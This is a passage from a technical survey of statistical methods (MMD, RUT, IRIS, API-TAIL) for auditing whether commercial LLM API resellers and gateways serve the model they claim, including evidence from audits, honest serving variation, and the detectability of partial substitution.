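Later audits examined companies that resell access to closed models. Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues identified 17 of these services, called shadow APIs, which 187 research papers had used, and tested three of the most popular. They used Gao and colleagues' test, with the developers' official APIs as the reference. For each reseller, they tested eight models on two sets of science and mathematics questions and three models on two sets of harmful requests, for a total of 22 comparisons.

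The test rejected 40 of the 66 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three rejections. One reseller failed 19 of its 22 comparisons, another failed 14 and the third failed 7. The endpoints sold as DeepSeek-Chat did worst on the science and mathematics questions, where all three resellers failed both sets. The researchers found no relationship between what a reseller charged relative to the official price and how much accuracy its customers lost.

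To check the method, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three that served the model they claimed and three that secretly served another. The equality test wrongly rejected the genuine endpoints 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%, but missed 18.7% of the substitutions. When GLM-4-9B, a small open model, replaced GPT-5, the test missed the swap 18% of the time. In Gao and colleagues' earlier simulations, the test detected every swap between unrelated model families. Zhang and colleagues used different prompts and models, so the test's power in one setting is a poor guide to its power in another.

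### Ten gateways

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten anonymised commercial gateways with a classifier rather than an equality test. They asked each of 24 models 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography through its developer's own API, and requested the reasoning steps and the answer in a fixed format. They trained the classifier on these responses to recognise each model by features such as correctness, the number and length of the steps, and the formatting. They then asked each gateway the same questions five times and counted how many of the 275 responses the classifier attributed to the claimed model.

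For GPT-5, this share was 97% on the official API and ranged from 13% to 97% across the nine gateways that offered the model, with four below 75%. For GPT-4o, it was 98% on the official API and between 47% and 95% at the ten gateways. One gateway was reliable for GPT-5 (94%) but not for Claude Sonnet 4 (58%).

These shares are harder to interpret than p-values. A gateway with a share of 60% might be sending 40% of requests to another model, or it might be serving the right model every time with settings that cause the classifier to misidentify it. The classifier's features include correctness and the number of reasoning steps, so reducing the model's reasoning effort could lower the share without any substitution. Lin and colleagues conclude only that the gateways may be routing requests to other models.

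They also found problems that a test on short, separate prompts would miss. In a 25-turn conversation, they gave the model an identity and a preference, changed the preference midway, and checked three times whether the model remembered. Over five conversations, GPT-4o on the official API passed all 15 checks, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini passed eight. The model that one gateway served as GPT-4o passed six. The gateway might have switched models, or it might have cut off the start of long conversations to save tokens. Single-prompt audits can't detect such truncation because they have no earlier turns to cut.

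Lin and colleagues also checked what the gateways charged for GPT-4o. Eight charged exactly the amount calculated from their published prices and reported token counts, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. A provider can overcharge like this and still pass every test of its output.

### Providers that declare their precision

Many providers on OpenRouter state the precision at which they serve a model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* used these labels to test whether a declared difference in precision shows up in the output. It covered three open-weight models, each served by three or four providers. The researchers asked each endpoint 80 times for a short string of random binary digits and 80 times for a string of random decimal digits. For each pair of providers, they trained a classifier to tell the two providers' strings apart and reported the better of the two AUROC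 results, where 0.5 means guessing.

The classifier could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs. DeepInfra served DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, and the classifier distinguished its strings from those of an 8-bit provider with an AUROC of 0.97. It failed only on the pair that served Llama-3.3-70B in bf16 and fp16, the two common 16-bit formats (AUROC 0.53).

Declared precision did not explain all the differences between providers. Two providers both declared 8 bits for Llama-3.3-70B, yet the classifier distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.67, nearly as high as the 0.68 to 0.74 between 8-bit and 16-bit providers. For Mistral-Nemo, it perfectly separated DekaLLM from DeepInfra, although both declared 8 bits. It also perfectly separated DekaLLM from the other two providers, one of which was Mistral, the model's developer, so DekaLLM was evidently the provider that differed from the rest.

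*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* attributes the gap between the two 8-bit Mistral-Nemo endpoints to kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a graphics card. That seems doubtful, because the gap is larger than the one between 4-bit and 8-bit DeepSeek. A hidden system prompt, a faulty chat template or an ignored temperature setting could also change how a model picks random digits, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

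The comparison had no trusted reference, so a difference between two providers does not show which, if either, serves the model correctly. Mistral's own endpoint differed from those of all three resellers, so all three fail if Mistral's version is the standard. If the standard is instead the published weights run at 16 bits, Mistral might fail too. *API-TAIL*, whose test allows for such variation, flagged 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time.

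### What a rejection shows

A rejection is evidence that an endpoint's output differed from the reference on the prompts and days tested. The p-value alone does not show why. The differences in the audits above had at least four different causes or likely causes: compression, less varied sampling, a missing space, and a model that reasons less than it should.

A rejection also does not mean that the answers are worse. For Llama-3.1 8B in the 2024 audit, the table compares each version's HumanEval score with how often the test rejected that version on the same 20 tasks.

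| Version | Tasks solved | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 72% | 0.29 |
| Fireworks | 68% | 1.00 |
| Local copy, 32-bit | 67% | 0.10 |
| Together | 66% | 0.27 |
| Deepinfra | 64% | 0.19 |
| Amazon | 52% | 1.00 |
| Local copy, 16-bit | 39% | 0.02 |
| Groq | 26% | 0.98 |
| Perplexity | 6% | 1.00 |

The test rejected the Fireworks and Amazon endpoints every time, although Fireworks did slightly better than the 32-bit reference and Amazon solved more tasks than the 16-bit reference. The two references differ by 28 percentage points, yet both count as honest under the audit's rules. Those rules guarantee that a 16-bit copy will almost always pass, but a buyer who cared about code would have done better with the rejected Fireworks endpoint.

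Rounding from 32 to 16 bits seems unlikely to lower a model's score by two-fifths, so some other difference in how the auditors generated the two sets of completions may have contributed. If so, the second reference may have made the test too lenient, and an endpoint with the same fault would have passed. The choice of reference can affect an audit's result as much as the statistical method does.

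The size of the MMD is a better guide to quality than the test's pass-or-fail result, but it is still rough. Its correlation with the gap in HumanEval scores was only moderate (R² = 0.392), and it did not show which version was better. Gao and colleagues suggest examining the answers by hand when the MMD is large, which is most useful for tasks that have no automatic check.

An auditor can infer even less about intent from a rejection. Zhang and colleagues say that even a fingerprint match with another model does not establish what the operator intended. A reseller may not know what it is selling. On medical exam questions, answers from the three resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints agreed with the official API's between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. The three may have bought access from the same supplier, which would explain such similar figures, but the researchers could not establish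 the cause. They suspect that the endpoints ran the genuine model with reasoning turned off or sharply reduced.

A fingerprint match can also be misleading. Two of the resellers' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, and the equality test rejected both on every question set used to test them. But their scores on competition mathematics were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API's, far closer than a model with 9 billion weights should get. The endpoints probably did differ from official GPT-5, since both the fingerprints and the equality test indicate a difference. The evidence that they served GLM-4-9B is much weaker, and an auditor who publicly named that model could be making a false accusation.

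## Honest variation and the composite null

Two providers can load identical weights and still serve slightly different distributions, because their machines do arithmetic differently and because each provider chooses its own settings, often without documenting them. An auditor therefore has to decide how much variation to accept before calling an endpoint dishonest.

### Rounding, batching and hardware

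Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bf16, a number format where the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.008. But adding 0.0016 to 1 rounds back down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 still leaves 1. A graphics card splits the long sums in a language model among many parallel units, and the split depends on the type of card, the number of cards and how many requests it processes together.

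Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed only in these respects. One reasoning model's score on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab traced this kind of variation in served models to changes in batch size. The company wrote routines that give the same results for any batch size, but these slow matrix multiplication by about 20% and still give different results on different types of GPU.

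Rounding matters less for equality tests than for exact matching. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first setup and "have" in the second. With sampling at temperature 1, the two next-token distributions are only about 0.03 apart in total variation distance.

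### Settings that providers choose

Software defaults can have much larger effects. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same 16-bit weights on the same type of GPU with six serving programs. They tried to hold every setting constant, but a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and only 61.9% with Ollama.

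Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to each prompt and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. After Pape and colleagues aligned such defaults, smaller differences remained, but no single numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered the scores.

Providers may also set their own default temperature, exclude unlikely tokens or add a system prompt. Some apply a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the raw score of every token already in the text. At temperature 1, a penalty of 1.5 cuts the odds of reusing a token by 78%.

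### Why exact equality is too strict

Suppose rounding changes an honest endpoint's probability of answering "yes" from 0.70 to 0.69. An audit of 50 questions will almost never detect the change, but an audit of about 18,000 has a 90% chance of flagging the endpoint, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Any good equality test behaves this way, so nearly every honest endpoint will fail with enough queries.

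A small formatting difference can sometimes be detected with few queries. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The answer was yes 87.0% of the time when the prompt used "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when it used "R.A. Fisher". About 300 answers to each version would be enough to detect this difference with 90% power. A provider's chat template could cause a similar shift if it differs from the reference template by a character or two.

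Cai and colleagues think such differences are already a problem for audits of ordinary size. They write that MMD testing "cannot be fully trusted" because different serving software can produce false results, and they cite the distances that Gao and colleagues reported for Together, a reputable provider. But Together passed Gao and colleagues' audit on all four models, as did Azure and Deepinfra.

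The test by Gao and colleagues nearly always detected 8-bit storage on the 70B models, but it rejected none of the eight 70B endpoints from these three companies and Fireworks more than 4% of the time. Any differences between the four companies' software were evidently too small to detect with 250 completions.

Cai and colleagues also compared greedy outputs from several services with their own and found no exact matches in 100 queries. This is a good reason to distrust exact matching, but weak evidence against MMD. Their warning is more justified when a default changes every answer, as with the space missing from Mistral's responses.

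### One reference or several

Testing against a single reference gives the auditor the most power, but the false-alarm rate is 5% only for endpoints that run the model exactly as the auditor does. For all other endpoints, the rate rises with the number of queries.

Alternatively, the auditor can test a composite null, under which several ways of serving the model count as honest. The auditor lists the permitted configurations and flags an endpoint only if none of them could plausibly have produced its answers. For example, Gao and colleagues' rule accepted either fp32 or fp16.

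A longer list of permitted configurations reduces false alarms but also reduces the test's power. Suppose the permitted configurations answer "yes" at least 65% of the time. Detecting an endpoint that answers "yes" 50% of the time with 90% power then takes about 90 questions, compared with about 50 when 70% is the only honest rate. An endpoint that answers "yes" 66% of the time will pass no matter how many questions the auditor asks, even if the provider has secretly compressed the weights.

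The auditor preserves the most power by comparing the endpoint with every permitted configuration and flagging it only if all the comparisons reject. Another method needs fewer comparisons. The auditor keeps one reference and raises the threshold until the most distant permitted configuration passes, but this can also let through configurations that aren't permitted. For example, if the permitted temperatures are 1 and 0.5, the model might answer "yes" 70% of the time at the first and 84% at the second. If the reference is the model at temperature 1 and the test measures only distance, as MMD does, a threshold that accepts 84% must also accept 56%, although neither temperature produces that rate.

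Acharyya and colleagues define honest variation by example. They wrote 72 versions of the Fisher question that a reader would consider equivalent. Their test takes a sample of these versions, compares each one's share of "yes" answers with the share for the question under test, and uses the smallest gap as its statistic. This greatly reduced the false alarms over "R.A.", and the test could still detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist".

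Adding versions without collecting more answers from each lowers the test's power, because one of the estimates is more likely to match by chance. The researchers needed at least 2 million answers to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 10%. They generated more than 20 million, which took about 100 hours on one graphics card and cost about $200.

### A tolerated distance

An auditor can set a tolerance ε instead of listing configurations, and test the null hypothesis that the distance between P and Q is at most ε. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) develops such a test from MMD. A pass means the endpoint is within the tolerance, not that it is identical to the reference.

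The auditor calculates the threshold for an endpoint at a distance of exactly ε from the reference, since this is the honest endpoint most likely to fail. A permutation test no longer gives a valid p-value, because an honest endpoint may differ from the reference.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) applies a tolerance, ε, to scores for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. The test works like a series of bets that the two models' scores differ. The auditor starts with one unit of money, and a small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet on the next ones. The test deducts a charge that depends on ε for each prompt, so differences within the tolerance can't produce a profit on average. If the money ever reaches 20 units, the auditor flags the model. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, even if the auditor checks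 after every batch and stops at any point.

Choosing ε is difficult. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting it to the distance between two distributions whose difference is known to be acceptable. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) proposes using the smallest difference that the test can detect with a chosen power. This is convenient, but the tolerance then depends on the sample size, so an auditor with fewer answers would accept larger differences.

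*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* describes a test whose null hypothesis is that the distributions are at least a certain distance apart, so a rejection is evidence that they are close. Drug regulators use the same logic when a manufacturer has to show that two drugs have similar effects. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) shows how to convert a test with a tolerance into an equivalence test. An honest provider could use an equivalence test to support its claim, which passing an ordinary equality test does not do.

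A single distance measures the size of a difference but not its cause. The Hamming test is far more sensitive to a wrong temperature than to 8-bit storage of Llama-3.1 8B, so a tolerance wide enough to allow for a wrong temperature would almost certainly allow for 8-bit storage too.

### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish honest changes in settings from model substitution. It assumes that a change in settings makes all of an endpoint's responses somewhat more or less predictable, while a substitute model produces individual responses that are unlikely under the claimed model at any temperature.

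The auditor sends one request per prompt and runs the claimed model locally on each returned text. For each token, the local model gives three numbers. The surprisal s is minus the logarithm of the token's probability, H is the average surprisal that the model would expect at that position, and σ² is the variance of the surprisal. The score of a whole response is

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²),

where t runs over its tokens. If the endpoint samples from the claimed model, z averages about zero and has a standard deviation of about 1. Subtracting H means that the score doesn't penalise a response merely because the prompt allowed many possible continuations.

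In the yes-or-no example, a "yes" scores −0.65 and a "no" scores 1.53. A response of ten such tokens would score above 3 only if at least eight were "no", which would happen in about one in 600 responses from an honest endpoint.

All these scores depend on the temperature at which the local model calculates its probabilities. An honest endpoint running at temperature 0.5 answers "yes" 84% of the time, so if the auditor scores its answers at temperature 1, the scores average −0.32 instead of zero. The auditor therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the batch's total score closest to zero.

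The auditor then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor generates responses locally under every permitted configuration, simulates 2,000 honest audits for each, and finds each configuration's 95th percentile of the count. The threshold is the highest of these percentiles, and an endpoint fails if its count exceeds it. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below about 5% for every permitted configuration, but not necessarily for others.

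The researchers permitted between 16 and 19 configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. These included different temperatures, limits on unlikely tokens, repetition and presence penalties, a default system prompt and lower-precision weights. The resulting thresholds were between 5 and 8 responses out of 200. If scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only 0.27 of 200 honest responses would score above 3 on average, so a large part of each threshold allows for unusual scores from honest responses.

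When the researchers scored every response at temperature 1 instead of fitting the temperature, the test lost all its power in three of the four combinations of model and request type. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a temperature, also did worse than their fitting method. It gives more weight to responses whose surprisal varies more, and it left more high scores among honest responses with penalties or system prompts. Those high scores raised the threshold for long Qwen responses from 5 to 10, and power fell from 0.69 to 0.06.

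### The trial on 26 endpoints

The researchers collected 143,955 responses through OpenRouter for about $30. They tested 17 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B, all of which they considered honest. Short requests had a limit of 30 tokens and a temperature of 0.5. Long requests allowed up to 400 tokens and left the sampling settings to the provider.

The researchers simulated 4,000 audits of 200 responses for each endpoint. The highest false-alarm rates for Qwen were 3.5% on short responses and 0.2% on long ones. For Gemma, they were 0.3% on short responses and 6.9% on long ones. Only the 6.9% rate exceeded the 5% target, and it was within the 10% limit the researchers had set for real endpoints.

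To measure power, they mixed real responses from substitute models with responses they generated locally with the claimed model. The table gives the power when the substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
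| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In two of them, increasing the number of requests to 400 raised the power on short responses to 0.62 and 0.71.

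More queries did not improve detection for long responses from the developer's own platform. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, the test's power was only 0.07. The paper says that this deployment "remains difficult to detect" but does not explain why.

The platform's default settings are a likely cause. When the researchers fixed the temperature at 0.5 for short responses, the test had some power against the same deployment. It also detected the same model more often on long responses when another company served it. If the platform's defaults exclude unlikely tokens, its responses would contain few tokens that are improbable under the claimed model, and a test that counts only high scores would find few of them.

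The paper has no section on limitations, but one is that the researchers could not verify that the 26 endpoints were honest. They relied on the providers' descriptions and a short check that each endpoint applied the requested temperature. They also set aside ten endpoints that used declared 4-bit weights, added a documented system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The test flagged one of these ten in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, even though its provider documents the system prompt.

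The list of permitted configurations has to match what providers do. When the researchers removed the penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9% on short responses. The list also includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the test is not designed to detect quantization, and it almost never flagged the three Qwen endpoints that declared 4-bit weights. A buyer worried about quantization would need a shorter list, and probably a different test.

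### Why MMD and RUT had no power

With the same permitted configurations and 200 short responses, API-TAIL had a power of 0.33 against Qwen3.6-27B (from another company) and 0.89 against Gemma-4-26B-A4B. MMD and RUT had no power against either.

These zeros probably come more from the thresholds than from the statistics. The researchers raised each test's threshold until the worst permitted configuration passed. MMD and RUT are very sensitive to temperature, and the permitted configurations included temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, although the requests specified 0.5. When only a tenth of the responses differ, the statistic is unlikely to cross a threshold high enough to accept such a large temperature change.

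The false-alarm rates support this explanation. They were at most 0.3% for RUT and 0.5% for MMD, far below the permitted 5%, so the thresholds were much higher than these endpoints required. The researchers had already excluded endpoints that ignored the requested temperature, so they could have used a shorter list for this comparison.

MMD was also at a disadvantage because it had only two responses per prompt from each side. With 200 requests, this produces about 2.2 times as much chance variation as ten responses to each of 20 prompts. But the small number of responses per prompt was not the only problem. A separate check on Qwen used ten responses per prompt, a temperature of 1 and 11 permitted configurations, which is closer to Gao and colleagues' design. MMD still had no power against either of the two substitutes tested, even when a quarter of the responses came from the substitute.

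The people who ran this comparison also designed API-TAIL, the winning test. They fixed the lists, thresholds and comparisons before scoring any of the collected responses, which left them less room to tune the outcome, but they also chose how to adapt the other two tests. An auditor could fit the temperature before running RUT, or use MMD to compare the endpoint with each permitted configuration separately. The comparison included neither version, so it is unclear how much of API-TAIL's advantage comes from counting odd responses and how much from fitting the temperature first.

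## Evasion by substituting only some responses

A provider can save money without replacing the claimed model everywhere. If it sends some requests to a cheaper model and answers the rest honestly, the auditor collects mostly genuine responses. Let ρ be the substitution rate, the share of requests that go to the cheaper model, and let R be the cheaper model's distribution. The endpoint then serves

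Q(y | x) = (1 − ρ) P(y | x) + ρ R(y | x).

Each response comes entirely from one model or the other. The calculations below assume that the provider randomly picks which responses to substitute, with the same ρ for every prompt, although a provider that recognised audits could vary ρ.

### Why a small share is hard to detect

The effect on both main tests follows from their definitions. MMD compares average features, and the average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so

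μ(Q) − μ(P) = ρ (μ(R) − μ(P)).

Squaring the length of each side gives

MMD(P, Q) = ρ² × MMD(P, R).

The distance that RUT uses also scales with ρ². If F(r) is the probability that a response from the cheaper model has a percentile of at most r, the corresponding probability for the mixture is (1 − ρ)r + ρF(r). This differs from r by ρ(F(r) − r), and the distance is the integral of the square of that difference.

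Substituting 20% of responses leaves 4% of the signal that full substitution would produce, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many samples. Substituting 10% leaves 1% and requires about 100 times as many. These figures are derived mathematically rather than measured in an experiment, and they hold for any kernel and any score. A better kernel makes MMD(P, R) larger but cannot change the fraction of the signal that remains.

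In the one-token example, the claimed model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the cheaper model 50%. The table shows the effect of substituting fewer responses. The last two columns give the number of answers needed from each side for MMD to have a 50% chance of flagging the endpoint, and the number of prompts at which RUT's average statistic reaches the 5% threshold.

| Substitution rate | "Yes" answers | MMD | Answers per side (MMD) | Prompts (RUT) |
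|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.08 | about 40 | about 22 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.02 | about 160 | about 88 |
| 20% | 66% | 0.0032 | about 1,000 | about 550 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.0008 | about 4,000 | about 2,200 |

The extra calls are affordable. The most expensive Wikipedia audit in Gao and colleagues' study cost $0.14, so 25 times as many calls would cost $3.50, and 100 times as many would cost $14. Variation among endpoints that do serve the claimed model is a bigger obstacle. Substituting 10% of responses lowers the share of "yes" answers by two percentage points, and the hypothetical rounding difference in the previous section lowered it by one. A test precise enough to detect the substitution will also start to flag endpoints that serve the claimed model.

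### Mixing in 8-bit responses

Cai and colleagues measured this loss of power on real model output. Using stored completions from Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, they mixed responses from the 8-bit versions into those from the originals, in steps of 20 percentage points. The rest of the design followed Gao and colleagues' simulations, with 25 Wikipedia prompts and the Hamming kernel. They ran 100 simulated audits for each mixture, with 1,000 permutations per audit. When a fifth of the responses came from the 8-bit model, the test's power was only about 5%, the rate at which it would flag an endpoint serving only the original model.

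The derivation predicts something close to this. If each audit used 250 completions, as Gao and colleagues' did, substituting 20% of responses gives the test about as much evidence as ten completions from a provider that substitutes every time, or less than one for each of 25 prompts. Cai and colleagues conclude that random substitution evades this test, but they showed this only for audits of one size.

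They limited the mixing analysis to the 70B models because the test's power on smaller ones stayed below 0.2, and was usually near 0.05, even when every response came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues' results for the same kind of change varied much more, with power of 0.79 for Llama-3 8B, 0.30 for Mistral 7B and 0.08 for Llama-3.1 8B. The highest and lowest of these figures belong to models of the same size, so size can't be the whole explanation. Power also depends on how much 8-bit storage changes a particular model's output.

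The gap on Llama-3 8B, between 0.79 and a figure below 0.2, is still hard to explain. The choice of prompts may account for some of it. Power on this model ranged from 0.11 on English prompts to 1.00 on French ones, and Gao and colleagues averaged over ten sets of prompts, while Cai and colleagues seem to have used one. Comparing characters instead of tokens would also have lowered power, to 0.30, but Cai and colleagues define their kernel on tokens. Their use of permutations to calculate p-values is an unlikely cause, because Gao and colleagues got similar power with and without permutations.

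### Responses that give the substitute away

The ρ² rule applies to tests that compare averages. An auditor can sometimes do better by looking for individual responses that the claimed model would almost never produce. Suppose the cheaper model in the example answers "maybe" a fifth of the time, and the claimed model never does. A single "maybe" then exposes the provider, no matter how many of the other answers come from the claimed model. With 10% substitution, one question in 50 gets a "maybe", so an auditor who asks about 115 questions has a 90% chance of seeing one. Detecting a fall in "yes" answers from 70% to 68% with the same probability takes about 4,600 questions.

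IRIS, the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, looks for such responses. It asks for short random strings, such as 16 binary digits, because language models are bad at producing random numbers and their biases differ from model to model. The auditor collects strings from a trusted copy of the claimed model and from several possible substitutes, then converts each string into 179 numbers that describe its format, symbol frequencies, run lengths and similar features. A classifier trained on these numbers estimates the probability that the claimed model produced a given string. If the probability is low enough, the string counts as a "tell".

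Let t be the share of the substitute's responses that are tells. Each query then has a probability of at least ρt of producing one, and the chance of seeing none in m queries is at most (1 − ρt)^m, which is less than e^(−ρtm). To keep the chance of missing the substitution below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (ρt)

queries. Halving the substitution rate now only doubles the number of queries, whereas MMD and RUT would need four times as many.

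When a small Qwen model was stored at 4 bits instead of 16, 42% of its responses to the 16-digit prompt were tells (t = 0.42). With ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives about 72 queries. The 95% confidence interval for t is 0.27 to 0.52, so the number of queries needed could be from 58 to 111. It also depends on the prompt. On a prompt for a number from a range of 100, only 6% of the 4-bit model's responses were tells, and removing features related to length and format reduced this to zero.

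### Why tells must be rare in honest responses

The formula ensures that a dishonest provider will probably produce a tell, but it doesn't account for tells from honest providers. In the Qwen experiment, the researchers compared t with an honest tell rate of about 5%. At that rate, an auditor who flagged an endpoint after a single tell would flag 97.5% of honest endpoints within 72 queries.

The auditor could instead count tells and flag only an unusually high number. With 72 queries and an honest rate of 5%, the threshold has to be eight tells to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. The test would then catch 10% substitution only 29% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time would take about 500 queries, and the number of queries needed would grow with 1/ρ², because the auditor must again detect a small rise in an average.

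Keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% over 72 queries requires that tells appear in no more than about 1 in 1,400 honest responses. If an auditor sees no tells in N honest responses, the rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so confirming a rate this low takes more than 4,300 honest responses without a single tell. With a threshold set from 1,000 responses, the false-alarm rate on the 16-digit prompt was between 9% and 14%.

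With about 3,000 responses per model, when the substitute was clearly different from the claimed model, the number of queries needed to detect it grew roughly in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the substitution rate. When the substitute was the same model at a slightly lower temperature, 256 queries were not enough to detect it at any substitution rate.

They used the more cautious method for their large trial, counting tells and comparing the count with a freshly measured honest rate. They took real responses from 17 models on OpenRouter, mixed them in known proportions, and simulated audits of 80 queries. The table gives the average power when the classifier's training data included the substitute and when it did not.

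| Substitution rate | Substitute seen in training | Substitute not seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Detection hardly depends on guessing the substitute correctly, which is useful because an auditor rarely knows which model a provider might use. But these averages leave out the hardest cases. The first column covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models because the researchers excluded pairs in which the substitute produced too few tells. Many of the excluded pairs were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3 or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and a smaller related model is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money. The false-alarm rate also varied widely, from zero for the typical pair to 56% for the worst. A stricter version of the test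 only reduced the worst case to 39%.

Counting tells also gives an estimate of ρ. If f is the share of tells in the audit and h is the honest rate, then

ρ ≈ (f − h) / (t − h).

The estimates were typically within about 0.04 of the true rate. If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, and therefore doesn't know t, setting t to 1 gives a lower bound on the rate. A customer could use such an estimate to argue for a partial refund, which rejecting equality alone would not support.

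*KBF* puts up to ten factual questions in each request. The same model answers all of them, so each substituted request provides more evidence. Two rounds of its audit still reached 95% power only when the provider substituted at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models.

### What the provider saves

A provider that substitutes fewer responses is harder to catch but saves less money. If the cheaper model costs a tenth as much to run, substituting half the responses cuts the provider's costs by 45%, while substituting a tenth cuts them by 9%. In the IRIS trial, a single audit detected substitution 96% of the time when half the responses were substituted and 30% of the time when a tenth were.

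For small ρ, the savings are proportional to ρ, but the extra risk of failing an MMD or RUT audit is proportional to ρ². However large the penalty for being caught, the savings outweigh the risk if the substitution rate is low enough. An equality test of fixed size can therefore limit how much a provider gains by cheating but can't remove the incentive. A test that looks for tells can remove it if tells are extremely rare in honest responses. The risk of being caught is then roughly ρtm, which shrinks no faster than the savings do, so a large enough penalty can make every substitution rate unprofitable.

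Mixing in a compressed copy of the same model may not save anything for a small provider. Keeping both a 16-bit and an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 210 gigabytes of memory, while the 16-bit copy alone takes 140 and could serve every request honestly. This kind of partial substitution makes sense only for a provider with enough traffic to keep several machines busy.

### Repeated audits

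A provider may pass one audit by luck but is unlikely to pass many. If each audit has a 30% chance of detecting the substitution, the chance of passing ten independent audits is about 3%. Repeated audits also make a false alarm more likely. If an endpoint serves the claimed model but has a 2% chance of failing each audit, it has an 18% chance of failing at least one of the ten.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error between the audits, for example by testing at the 0.5% level in each of ten. This requires choosing the number of audits in advance and makes each one less powerful. An auditor can instead keep a running score, as in the betting test in the previous section. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the auditor multiplies it by the ratio of the answer's probability under the suspected mixture to its probability under the claimed model.

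For 20% substitution in the one-token example, each "yes" multiplies the score by 0.66/0.70, or about 0.94, and each "no" multiplies it by 0.34/0.30, or about 1.13. If the provider substitutes nothing, the average multiplier is 1, so flagging at a score of 20 again keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If the provider substitutes 20% of answers, the score reaches 20 after about 800 answers on average. An auditor who asks 100 questions a week would catch this provider in about eight weeks. At 10% substitution, it would take about 32 weeks.

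This calculation assumes that the auditor knows both models' probabilities and has guessed ρ correctly. *SLICE* (2026) describes a sequential test that does not need the probabilities and applies it to simulated streams of real replies to two of IRIS's prompts. On both prompts, each model's most common reply was one the other almost never gave, so a single reply was usually strong evidence of which model had answered. Closely related models would be much harder to tell apart.

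IRIS fixes the number of queries beforehand so that a customer knows what an audit will cost before starting. According to the paper, an auditor could combine the approaches by using this number as the limit for a sequential test.

These calculations assume that the provider chooses independently for each request which model will answer. In practice, substituted responses may come in runs, for instance because a gateway keeps each session on the same server. One simulation used GPT-4o-mini as the claimed model and 30% substitution. IRIS's power over 80 queries fell from 1.00 with independent choices to 0.77 when the runs averaged 16 requests, because 80 queries then contain only about five independent choices. An auditor can reduce this problem by spreading queries over different sessions and times of day.

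### Faults that affect only some requests

Partial substitution can also happen by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August made the problem worse, and the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour on 31 August.

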